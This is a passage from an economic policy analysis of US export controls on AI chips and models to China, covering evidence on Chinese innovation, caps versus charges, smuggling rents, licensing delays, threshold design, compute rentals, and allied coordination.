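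Research assistants checked the models on 500 documents from 2025, and the published results cover whether tariffs affected the company. The three models agreed 94 per cent of the time, and the humans disagreed with them in 6 per cent of those cases. Llama, the main model in the 2025 version, missed 18 per cent of the documents that humans marked as affected by tariffs and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the others. Correcting for such errors raised the estimated share of affected documents from 37 to 44 per cent.

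Those error rates do not apply to research spending, which is harder to identify because the model has to find both a change and its cause. Iacoviello (2026), in *Discussion of “Geoeconomic Pressure”*, also points out that a yes-or-no answer does not show the size of a change, and that Llama seems to miss cuts in investment. If it also misses cuts in research, the average score is too high.

Another problem is that many companies do not disclose the effects of export controls. Only 25 per cent of a group of 100 Chinese companies on American control lists appeared in the data as affected, compared with 7 per cent of other Chinese companies. The difference shows that the method picks up real exposure, but it misses most of the listed companies. Companies that do disclose effects may want to reassure investors or please Beijing by promising to replace foreign technology.

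Even accurately reported research spending is not evidence of successful innovation. SMIC told investors that it had reserved 7 billion yuan for research after the United States put it on the Entity List. That research could produce a better manufacturing process, repeat what TSMC worked out years ago, or produce nothing useful.

### Patents after earlier controls

Patents measure results somewhat more directly. CEPA describes a study of controls from 2007 to 2019 on dual-use technology (goods with civilian and military uses). The study found that Chinese manufacturers responded with "more high-quality innovations" and bought more from non-American suppliers.

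In 2006 the US government proposed to restrict exports of 77 types of product to China if they might have military uses. After public comments it dropped 18 and controlled the remaining 59 from June 2007. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use data up to 2013 to compare Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

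| Outcome | Estimated effect of the 2007 rule |
|---|---|
| Importers' purchases of controlled products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Importers' purchases of controlled products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Importers' research spending | +49.1% |
| Importers' patent applications | +41.3% |
| Domestic suppliers' patent applications related to controlled products | +361% |

The last figure is large because it is measured from a very low level. The increase is only about 0.07 applications per supplier a year. The supplier result also relies on tax records from 2014, the earliest available. Companies that had learned to make the controlled products by then were more likely to appear as suppliers, which would exaggerate the estimated response.

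The evidence on importers is stronger, though not conclusive. The number of granted patents also rose, so the increase was not just in worthless applications. But when Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the effect on research spending was no longer statistically significant. The government had also kept products on the list partly because they were hard to get elsewhere, so their importers may have had more reason to innovate even without the rule. Importers' sales fell by 3.4 per cent, which suggests that the extra research did not make up for the lost inputs during those years.

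Studies of later restrictions have found different effects on innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that listed companies did more research and filed more patent applications between 2017 and 2022. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) found that American restrictions reduced the number and quality of targeted companies' patents, mainly because those companies worked less with American inventors. Companies that were already strong innovators had smaller declines.

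Both findings could be right if losing a supplier encourages research while losing foreign colleagues makes it less productive. The net effect on a company would then depend on which loss affected it more. Patent counts alone are biased towards showing more innovation, because a company can file many minor patents to show that it is responding. For chips, the better measure is how many working processors and memory stacks factories produce.

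### How many chips China makes

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 of its 910 series in 2025. The Hudson Institute puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips. That is about 160,000 to 400,000 H100 equivalents. Its rivals would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, so Huawei's output would be 0.9 to 2.3 per cent of theirs.

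Output is low partly because of the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield below 50 per cent on a process where TSMC reaches 90. If a wafer has room for 60 chips, SMIC gets at most 30 good ones and TSMC gets 54, so each good SMIC chip costs at least 1.8 times as much even if the wafers cost the same. Yields normally improve with experience, and raising a yield from 40 to 50 per cent would increase output by a quarter without new machines.

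Memory may limit production even if yields improve. Measured by 16-bit speed, one B300 equals about 3.3 of Huawei's 910C chips, so the range for 2026 corresponds to between 206,000 and 532,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight memory stacks, so Huawei would need 1.6 to 4.3 million stacks, and American controls restrict their import. If Chinese memory makers could supply 2 million stacks, a hypothetical figure, and Huawei had no foreign stock left, it could finish only 250,000 910Cs, however many processors SMIC made.

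Counts of Huawei chips also overstate what Chinese factories have learned. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million of the processors used in the 910B for Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. If Huawei turned 2 million of them into working chips, their combined 16-bit speed would match that of about 760,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's central estimate for all Chinese firms' chips is 904,000 H100 equivalents. Much of the apparent growth in Chinese production may therefore have come from processors made in Taiwan, which gave SMIC no manufacturing experience.

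### Did the controls cause the growth?

Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's motive to build its own AI capability. That motive was already strong before the chip rules. China set up a large state semiconductor fund in 2014, and its 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness. The controls therefore cannot explain all the growth since 2022.

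Policies that predate the controls explain Chinese chipmakers' funding better than they explain demand for their chips. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, despite years of state support for Chinese chipmakers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50 per cent. Huang had an interest in blaming the controls, but Chinese developers probably would not have moved so quickly to slower chips with worse software if they could have bought Nvidia's best ones.

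By 2026 the Chinese government was providing some of the protection itself. When the US government allowed H200 sales, the Chinese government held Chinese companies back from buying the chips. Lifting an American control therefore no longer guarantees that Huawei will lose the customers it gained because of it, and the part of Huawei's sales that depends on American policy has probably shrunk.

The controls on tools have the opposite effect, but a weaker one than they could. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment and that gaps in the rules on servicing help its factories keep restricted machines running. Growth that depends on imported machines shows that the tool controls are incomplete, rather than that Chinese companies have learned to do without foreign machines. AEI mentions a strong Chinese AI model from June 2026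 that its developer reportedly trained on domestic chips. This is weak evidence about production, because a single developer can gather enough chips for one model while the country as a whole remains short.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most useful evidence would come from a difference-in-differences comparison of Chinese products that received similar state support before the controls but faced different foreign restrictions afterwards. The analyst should remove the effect of subsidies that Beijing had committed before a control, because they are a separate cause, but not the effect of subsidies it added because of the control. Those are part of the response, and removing their effect would make the control look less counterproductive than it was. To tell the two apart, researchers would need the dates and recipients of state funding, but Goldberg and colleagues found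 that much Chinese support comes from local governments and is very hard to trace.

The timing of Huawei's orders would also help identify what drives its growth. If the cause is the controls on finished chips, orders from private customers should jump soon after each tightening, and jump more at companies that had relied on the newly banned chip. If the cause is state policy, orders should follow new funding or instructions to buy Chinese chips, including at companies that never used the banned chip. Nvidia's halt in H200 sales in late 2026 could provide such a test, although Beijing was restricting the same purchases.

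To learn whether those orders are creating a competitive industry, the analyst would need SMIC's yields and costs at each level of cumulative output, excluding chips that TSMC made. If the cost of making chips with Chinese-made tools fell, that would suggest the industry can last. If costs stayed flat, or fell only while supplies of imported machines and memory lasted, China would have a substitute that depends on protection. Sales to foreign customers who are free to buy Nvidia's chips would be even better evidence of competitiveness, as exports were for French cotton.

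## Choosing between bans, caps, charges and licences

A government that wants fewer chips to reach another country can ban sales, cap their number, charge for each chip, or license sales case by case. The January 2026 rule on the H200 combines a cap, a charge and case-by-case licences. The choice affects how many chips get through when demand differs from the forecast, who profits from the shortage, and how much effort companies put into getting round the rule.

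### When a cap and a charge give the same result

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $27,000, and Chinese companies would buy 500,000 at that price but only 300,000 at $33,750. The US government could cut sales to 300,000 with a charge of $6,750 a chip or with a cap of 300,000. China would get the same amount of compute either way.

The charge and the cap differ in who receives the scarcity rent of about $2 billion (300,000 × $6,750). The Treasury collects it under the charge, while under the cap it goes to whoever has permission to sell or buy. When Japan capped its car exports to the United States in the 1980s, Japanese carmakers raised their prices and kept much of the rent. A government can capture the rent from a cap by auctioning the permits. Companies would bid up to $6,750 for each, so the Treasury would receive about as much as it would from the charge.

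A ban is a cap of zero. It allows no legal sales, so any profit from the shortage goes to smugglers.

The cap and the charge are equivalent only if the government predicts demand correctly. If Chinese companies want more chips than the government expected, the price rises under a cap while sales stay at 300,000, whereas under a charge sales rise and the price stays at $33,750.

### Weitzman's rule

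In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which instrument does better when a government has to set it before it knows what the sales are worth. For chips, the result is:

average advantage of the charge = variance of the government's error × (v − h) ÷ (2 × v²)

Here v is how fast the value of one more chip falls as sales grow, and h is how fast the harm from one more chip rises. The charge is better if v is larger than h, and the cap is better if h is larger. A larger error makes the choice matter more but does not change which instrument is better.

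Suppose the government expects that, once 300,000 chips have been sold, one more sale would bring $10,000 of benefit and do $10,000 of harm. It can set a cap of 300,000 chips or a charge of $10,000 per chip. The benefit turns out to be $4,000 higher than expected, and it falls by $2,000 with every further 100,000 chips. Under the charge, companies buy 200,000 more chips than the cap would allow.

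| Rise in harm per chip with every further 100,000 | Benefit of the extra 200,000 chips | Harm they do | Better instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2.4 billion | $2.1 billion | Charge, by $0.3 billion |
| $4,000 | $2.4 billion | $2.8 billion | Cap, by $0.4 billion |

If the benefit were $4,000 lower than expected, sales under the charge would fall by 200,000 and the advantages would be the same.

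Which row resembles AI chips depends on the goal. If the goal is denial, harm may rise steeply once China has enough chips to train a particular kind of model, which favours a cap. If the goal is delay, the lag formula implies that each extra chip shortens China's lag by less than the one before. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, 100,000 H200s shorten the lag by nearly five days if China already has 2.8 million H100e, but by less than three days if it has 5 million. Harm that grows this slowly favours a charge, especially if the government knows little about what the restriction costs.

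Two features of the chip trade strengthen the case for a cap. First, a breakthrough that makes chips more valuable to Chinese developers probably also makes them more dangerous, so a charge would allow more exports just when the US government wanted fewer. Second, Weitzman counted everyone's benefits, but a US agency that ignores Chinese buyers' gains has less reason to welcome extra sales when demand is strong.

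### How much rent a 25 per cent charge leaves

Chinese companies reportedly ordered H200s at about $27,000 each, according to IFP. A 25 per cent charge on that price is $6,750, which brings the cost to $33,750. The remaining rent depends on what buyers would have been willing to pay.

| What buyers would pay | Rent before the charge | Rent after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the price ($33,750) | $6,750 | Nothing |
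| 1.5 times ($40,500) | $13,500 | $6,750 |
| 2 times ($54,000) | $27,000 | $20,250 |

If a cap keeps chips this scarce, several parties could capture the remaining rent. Nvidia could raise its price. If it kept the price low to please its customers, companies such as ByteDance and Tencent would gain. They could pass some of the rent on to their own customers or keep it by charging the market rate for use of the chips. Chinese officials who approve imports could also demand something in return, such as orders for domestic chips.

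Black-market prices suggest that the rent could be far larger, though they are weak evidence of what buyers would pay if sales were legal. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price.

A smuggler with a few hundred servers can sell only to the most desperate buyers, while a company legally selling 300,000 chips must also find a buyer for the last one, who will pay much less. The black-market price also compensates smugglers for the risk of arrest, and it changes quickly with supply. Earlier in 2026, The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* put the price at about 7 million yuan ($1 million), nearly double its previous level, after a crackdown on smuggling. By late November the asking price had more than tripled from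 there. Some of the later prices may not have led to any sales, because *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that resellers in Shenzhen said they had run out of B300s.

For the H200, the grey-market premium was small when Chinese companies expected legal supplies. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) reported that a legal module of eight would cost around 1.5 million yuan, against more than 1.75 million on the grey market, a premium of about 17 per cent. If the legal price excluded the 25 per cent charge, the module would have cost 1.875 million yuan with the charge added, more than on the grey market.

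The premium was much larger by October 2026, when China was holding back imports. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university procurement result that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, about $62,000, or 2.3 times the $27,000 price. Two cards are weak evidence, and the figure may include tax and a dealer's margin. But the premium evidently depends on how many legal chips buyers can get, so the range of 1.5 to 2 times is an illustration rather than a forecast.

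### Does the charge remove the incentive to smuggle?

A smuggler's profit is at most the price in China minus the price abroad. In the example, someone who buys an H200 for $27,000 and sells it for between $40,500 and $54,000 makes $13,500 to $27,000 before expenses.

If Chinese companies could buy as many legal H200s as they wanted at $33,750, nobody would pay a smuggler more than that. A smuggler could then make at most $6,750 per chip, which might not cover the cost and risk. Legal supply is what reduces the smuggler's margin, and the charge limits how far it falls. Raising the charge to 50 per cent would collect more revenue but let smugglers make up to $13,500 per chip.

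The effect of a 25 per cent charge on smuggling therefore depends on whether legal buyers can get enough chips. If a cap leaves many buyers without chips, the price in China stays high and smugglers can still make most of the original margin. The incentive to smuggle then remains because of the shortage, rather than because the charge is too small.

Legal supply stayed scarce in 2026, mostly because Beijing withheld import approval. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that Chinese technology companies wanted the H200s held in Hong Kong. The January rule also did not legalise Blackwell chips. If a B300 server costs about $600,000 in the United States and sells for $3.4 million in Shenzhen, a smuggler can make up to $2.8 million on each. Legal H200s could lower the Shenzhen price to the extent that buyers accept them instead, and 方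 reports that buyers who cannot find B300s have to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s.

### Who pays the charge?

The charge is legally a tariff on imports. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposes it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Chips for most domestic uses are exempt, so the charge falls mainly on chips intended for re-export. Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation does not allow this refund, known as drawback.

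The economic effect is therefore a tax on exports to China. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) thinks the charge was probably a condition for allowing the sales, but Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that the proclamation does not link the two. So the president could change or end the charge without changing the export rule. Customs calculates the tariff from the chips' value at import, so the charge will be less than $6,750 if that value is lower than the price in China.

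The company that pays the tariff may not bear its cost. Economists usually say a tax falls on the seller when supply is fixed, but for chips, who bears it depends on whether supply to China is fixed or only total world supply.

Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips that it can sell only in China, where the market price is $48,000 per chip. A charge of $6,750 per chip does not change the number of chips or what buyers will pay for them, so the price stays at $48,000 and Nvidia keeps $41,250. If Nvidia had been selling at only $27,000, it could raise its price to $33,750 without losing a customer, and the charge would come out of the buyers' rent.

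Now suppose that Nvidia cannot make more chips, but an American company will pay $27,000 for each one that China does not buy. Nvidia will sell to a Chinese buyer only if it keeps at least $27,000 after the charge, so the buyer has to pay $33,750 or go without. The Chinese side bears almost all of the cost. This case fits newly made H200s in 2026, when other customers were waiting for the same memory and factory capacity, while the first case fits old stock that nobody else wanted.

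### Designing chips to fit the threshold

Where a tax rate jumps at a certain income, unusually many self-employed people report earning just under it. Economists call this bunching, and they use the size of the cluster to estimate how strongly people respond to the tax. Chip designers have a much stronger incentive to stay just under an export threshold, because a chip that scores slightly too high loses the whole restricted market, while a higher tax rate usually applies only to income above the line.

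| Chip | Limit it had to meet | The chip's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | Data exchange below 600 gigabytes a second | 400 |
| H800 | Data exchange below 600 gigabytes a second | 400 |
| H20 | Processing score below 2,400 | 2,368 |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both its limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by cutting back whichever feature its customers would miss least. It slowed the H800's data exchange, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the chip also has weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses.

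Under the 2023 rule's limit on performance per unit of area, a chip with the H20's performance score also had to stay below 3.2 points per square millimetre. The H20 has about 2.9 because Nvidia used a full-sized Hopper chip of 814 square millimetres and switched off much of its processing power. Unless the disabled parts were already faulty, the threshold wasted factory capacity that could have produced a faster chip for another buyer, and Nvidia's lost sales do not include that loss.

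Officials seem to have fitted the threshold to existing chips in January 2026. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just below the limit of 21,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security also set a memory-bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the MI325X reaches 6,000. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, and sellers must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. These conditions largely prevent bunching, because Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit the limit.

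A limit on chip speed raises the price of compute but does not cap a country's total, since companies can buy more of the slower chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's B300 has 23.6 times the processing score of the H20 but only 5.16 times as much per dollar. Compared with the H200, it has 3.54 times the score per chip and 2.57 times the score per dollar. A buyer limited to H200s therefore pays 2.57 times as much for the same processing score, and the 25 per cent charge increases this to 3.2 times. By this measure the speed limit raises the price of compute much more than the charge does, even before the buyer pays for the extra electricity and networking.

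A limit on memory bandwidth mainly restricts inference, which means running trained models for users. When the rules had no such limit, Nvidia could make the H20 attractive for inference despite its low processing score. Combining a bandwidth limit with a processing limit leaves chip designers fewer ways around the controls, provided that a chip has to meet both.

Only a limit on quantity restricts total compute, and a new chip design cannot get around it. The January cap is a poor example because it limits the number of chips of each type, not their combined computing power. It also depends on how many chips of that type Nvidia or AMD has shipped to American customers, which is unrelated to how much compute would be dangerous in China. IFP's estimate that the cap could allow between 787,000 and a million H200s relies on sales from earlier years. Nvidia recorded only 23,000 sales of H100s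 and H200s in the last quarter of 2025, so a cap of half of current shipments would have allowed fewer than 12,000 a quarter.

### What delay and uncertainty cost

Case-by-case licensing lets officials use information that a fixed threshold or charge leaves out, such as who the buyer is and how it plans to use the chips. But applications take time, and their outcomes are uncertain.

Suppose a chip earns its owner $10,000 in its first year and 30 per cent less each year after that, for a total of $27,700 before it becomes obsolete after five years. If approval takes a year and the chip becomes obsolete on the same date, the owner loses the first year's $10,000. This loss is larger than the $6,750 charge and, unlike the charge, raises no government revenue. A delay keeps compute from the restricted country for a while, but a government that wants this could openly set a later date, so that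 companies would not have to guess.

Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong seven months after President Trump announced the sales. At the rate in the example, a seven-month delay costs about $5,800 a chip, though Beijing caused some of this delay.

Uncertainty about licences also discourages sales that the government would have approved. Suppose an American customer offers Nvidia $27,000 for a chip, and a Chinese customer offers $30,000 if officials grant a licence. If they refuse, Nvidia has to resell the chip late for $15,000. With an 80 per cent chance of approval, the Chinese order is worth 0.8 × $30,000 + 0.2 × $15,000 = $27,000 on average, so the risk of refusal cancels out the $3,000 premium.

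When officials decide who gets valuable permits, companies spend money trying to influence them, which economists call rent-seeking. At $6,750 to $20,250 a chip, licences for 100,000 H200s are worth $0.7 billion to $2 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of lobbying. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to speed up approvals. His pressure may have been a sensible response to a slow office, but it shows that approvals can depend heavily on one official's priorities.

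Bloomfield and Gordon argue that switching between strict and lax rules combines the disadvantages of both. Chinese companies stockpile when the rules are lax, while American companies cannot count on the Chinese market when they plan research. They propose strict, stable controls together with tax credits for the industries that lose sales. They point out that during the Cold War the government could compensate technology companies through research funding and its own purchases. It paid for 65 per cent of American research and development in 1960 but only 19 per cent in 2024.

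The credits would weaken companies' reasons to lobby against controls. They might also be wasted on a company like Nvidia, which already returns far more to shareholders than it spends on research. Bloomfield and Gordon reply that the government can aim credits narrowly at additional research, and that the size of the future market affects investment even when factories are full. Their reply is more convincing for smaller suppliers, because losing a customer is more likely to determine whether their projects go ahead.

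### Judging the January 2026 rule

Neither the cap nor the charge determined how many H200s China received in 2026. Nvidia sold roughly 80,000 in the quarter to October, far below the cap. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, according to Reuters, but Beijing restricted their imports. The charge therefore mostly divided money between the Treasury, Nvidia and the buyers. It could have raised up to $0.6 billion on $2.4 billion of sales.

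The design would have mattered more if Beijing had allowed free imports. The cap was much too high to achieve denial. About 20,000 H200s can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 14 weeks, and the cap would have allowed more than 40 times as many chips. A charge is a reasonable instrument for delay, but 25 per cent adds little to the price increase that the speed limit already causes. The best argument for the rule is that it replaced a ban with revenue and some legal supply, while preventing new chips designed to fit the threshold.

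A simpler rule would set a yearly limit in H100e and auction the permits. This would cap total compute directly, and the Treasury would collect most of the rent without guessing the right charge. The auction price would also indicate how scarce chips were in China. However, the highest bidder could be the company the US government most wants to deny chips, so officials would still have to screen bidders.

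### Controls on AI models

Copying a model, unlike making another chip, costs almost nothing. Someone who steals one copy of the weights can run the model on any suitable computer. Nearly all the harm comes with that first copy, so under Weitzman's rule a ban on exporting the weights makes more sense than a charge. Harm from access over the internet may build up more gradually. A competitor would need a great many of the model's answers to train its own model on them, so a limit on each customer's use could work.

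The June 2026 order restricted access so broadly that Anthropic had to shut its models down for everybody. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from a model, 2 per cent of it from customers the government wants to exclude. Shutting the model down for 18 days would cost $493 million in revenue, while excluding only those customers over the same period would cost $10 million. The government would have done better to give the developer time to build a system for checking customers first, even if the system cost tens of millions.

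The shutdown also did not make the models more available to Americans, because domestic customers lost access too. Cutting off only foreign users can help domestic customers by freeing up chips.

Thresholds for models go out of date even faster than those for chips. The abandoned diffusion framework would have controlled the weights of closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, so a rule based on that figure would have missed them. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but developers could then bunch below it by making their models do worse on the government's tests.

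### Renting compute instead of selling chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid most of the January rule by renting chips abroad. The Internet Governance Project, which opposes the controls, cites a report that ByteDance was working with a company in Malaysia on a project with about 36,000 B200s. Together, these have about as much compute as 83,000 H100s, slightly more than all the H200s Nvidia is estimated to have sold to China in the quarter to October. The chips were faster than the rule allowed in China, and they could be shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia without the 25 per cent charge. By leasing them out, the Malaysian company could collect some of the scarcity rent that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia or the US Treasury.

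A large advantage of renting chips to China instead of selling them is that the government imposing the controls can end access later. If Nvidia sells China 100,000 chips that last five years, China gets 500,000 chip-years of computing whatever happens later. If a cloud company rents out the same chips and the government ends the arrangement after a year, China gets 100,000 chip-years. Because the government can correct a mistake, it can allow more access through rentals than through sales. It can also require the cloud company to record who uses the chips and for how long, which is very hard to do for chips inside China.

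The advantage is smaller if the customer finishes its most important work quickly. A developer that rents chips for three months to train a model can copy the weights home and keep using them after the contract ends. Chinese companies also know that the US government may cut them off, so they will pay less for rented compute or buy domestic chips as insurance. 方, citing Reuters, reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips.

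Rental prices are an early indication of the November rule's effect. The price of renting a B300 in China rose by nearly 10 per cent after mid-November, while the American price fell by 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. Renting in China therefore became about 18 per cent more expensive relative to renting in the United States. This is consistent with the rule pushing Chinese customers out of foreign data centres and towards chips at home. But the dates do not match exactly, American prices were already falling because supply there had improved, and Nvidia's halt in H200 sales became public at almost the same time.

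## Allies, threats and retaliation

A ban, a cap or a charge on American sales achieves little if companies in other countries will supply what American ones withhold. Because much of the chip supply chain is outside the United States, the controls depend on the cooperation of other governments, most of which feel less threatened by China than Washington does. Game theory helps explain why these governments hesitate. Research on sanctions shows how often pressure has worked, though its results are easy to misread.

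### Why each supplier wants to sell

Suppose countries A and B make equally good chipmaking tools. If both sell to the restricted country, each earns $3 billion a year. If only one sells, it takes the other's customers and earns $6 billion. Each country gains security worth $5 billion a year only if neither sells, because one seller can supply everything the restricted country wants. The table gives A's yearly gain first and B's second, in billions of dollars.

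| | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A sells** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B restricts, A gets $6 billion by selling and $5 billion by restricting. If B sells, A gets $3 billion by selling and nothing by restricting. A does better by selling in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore sell and get $3 billion each, though they would get $5 billion each if both restricted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

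Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose each country restricts sales until it catches the other selling, and then sells for ever. Cheating brings A an extra $1 billion a year until B notices, and costs it $2 billion a year afterwards. If B notices within a year, A should restrict unless it values next year's money at less than a third of this year's. Slower detection weakens the deterrent. If A values each year's money at 70 per cent of the previous year's, cheating pays when B takes more than three years to notice.

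Repetition does not help if one country cares much less about the security threat. Suppose the security is worth only $2 billion to B. B then gets $2 billion when both restrict and $3 billion when both sell, so A cannot deter B by threatening to sell as well. To get B to restrict, somebody has to pay it or penalise it for selling.

The table does not fit every product. ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines, so no rival can take its customers if the Dutch government stops the sales. The Dutch lose profit, but they don't have to worry that another country will cheat. The dilemma applies more to tools that American and Japanese firms both sell.

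Sanctions on Russia show how unevenly a coalition can act. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, estimate that the 2022 and 2023 sanctions cut Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries by about 24 per cent relative to its trade with others. The effect was strongest for the United States and Canada and weakest for Britain and Japan. European Union members adopt sanctions jointly, but the effect was strong in Sweden and Poland and weak in Malta and Latvia. Some of this variation may reflect what each country used to trade with Russia rather than how strictly it enforced the sanctions.

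### Payments, penalties and American law

In the example where B gains only $2 billion from security, if A restricts, B earns $4 billion more by selling than by restricting. To get B to restrict for one year, the United States would have to pay it at least $4 billion or threaten a penalty larger than that. It would have to repeat the payment every year, but a threat that B believes costs nothing, because B complies and nobody has to impose the penalty.

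Companies that accept subsidies under the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 must not substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China. The Biden administration also gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to send some restricted equipment to their own factories there. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), Lind and Mastanduno argue that the waivers put the unity of the coalition ahead of the effectiveness of the controls.

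The US bases the penalties on the foreign direct product rule and related claims of authority over foreign goods. In October 2023 it claimed authority over advanced lithography machines from any country, however little American content they had. In December 2024 it extended its claims to some foreign tools containing as little as one American chip. A toolmaker that defies these rules risks losing American parts and software, which makes selling to China much less attractive than it is in the table.

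Heavy use of this power gives foreign firms a reason to redesign their products without American parts. Lind and Mastanduno cite satellites, where the American share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005 under similar rules. The comparison has no control group, so it cannot show how much of the fall the rules caused.

Washington can threaten either a foreign company or its government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) illustrates this choice with ASML and the Dutch government. In their model, threatening firms works well when many small firms use a rival's technology that becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. Each firm that gives in makes the technology less useful to the others, so they have less reason to hold out, but it ignores this harm when deciding. A government resists more because it takes the whole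 loss into account.

But a threat to a government can combine pressure on several industries. Suppose that ending its Chinese sales would cost ASML $3 billion, while losing American supplies would cost ASML $2 billion and other Dutch companies $4 billion. ASML would refuse the American demand to end the sales, but the Dutch government would agree, because refusing would cost Dutch companies $6 billion and agreeing would cost them $3 billion. The model's argument for threatening firms is weak in this case because ASML is one large company rather than many small ones.

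### Four allies

The table summarises the positions that Lind and Mastanduno describe, as they stood in 2025.

| Supplier | Reasons to sell | Reasons to restrict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's Chinese customers; no direct threat from China | American pressure; China's support for Russia | Agreed to limits, but would not stop ASML from filling orders for older machines |
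| Japan | China is its largest trading partner | Territorial dispute and a long history of conflict | Adopted controls without naming China; resisted extending them to chemicals |
| South Korea | Large Chinese market; fear of retaliation | American alliance and legal reach | Passed no controls of its own; its firms cut sales to comply with American rules |
| Taiwan | China is its largest trading partner; fear of provoking it | Military threat from China; American legal reach | TSMC received a waiver for its factory in China |

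A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress". The Netherlands resembles the country in the game that gains little from security, so a threatened penalty probably influenced the Dutch more than the prospect of future cooperation. Japan is closer to the first example, in which both countries prefer joint restriction and mainly need assurance that the other will keep to it.

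The order in which governments act also matters. The United States announced its controls before its partners did, and Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile older lithography machines and chemicals. An analyst who dates a coalition's controls from the American announcement would therefore expect an effect too early.

### What CoCom achieved

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their controls through CoCom, an informal committee with no treaty. It met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc.

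The clearest benefit of the embargo on the Soviet Union was delay. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain was judging a policy he had managed, but Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet technology imports, also concluded that the embargo "probably" constrained Soviet military development. Soviet spies and front companies then undid much of the delay. The Pentagon calculated from leaked KGB documents that the spies and front companies had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

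Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's own problems held it back more than CoCom's export controls did. Managers had to meet production quotas, and adopting a new technology put those quotas at risk. This makes the effect of the controls hard to isolate, because the Soviet Union could not use the technology it stole and might not have used legal imports much better.

The committee's discipline weakened over time. Members could ask for exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s they asked for thousands a year. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, at first refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. It changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar ones, as the payoff table would predict. The machines helped a Leningrad shipyard make quieter submarine propellers.

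American pressure also caused a crisis among the allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the order and fulfil their contracts. These disputes were in addition to the lost exports, whose value the National Academies panel tried to estimate in 1987.

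Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to be harder to sustain than those on the Soviet bloc. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of several important suppliers. The Soviet army also directly threatened Western Europe, whereas the Netherlands is far from China. No standing body now coordinates the controls, and Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones at using the technology they obtain.

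The comparison with CoCom is less discouraging for the most advanced chipmaking tools. By the 1980s CoCom was trying to control personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop, whereas only one company makes extreme-ultraviolet machines, and Lind and Mastanduno do not report that China has obtained any. They cite Huawei's 2023 phone and DeepSeek's 2025 model as evidence that controls speed up Chinese innovation, but they do not estimate how much China would have innovated without the controls.

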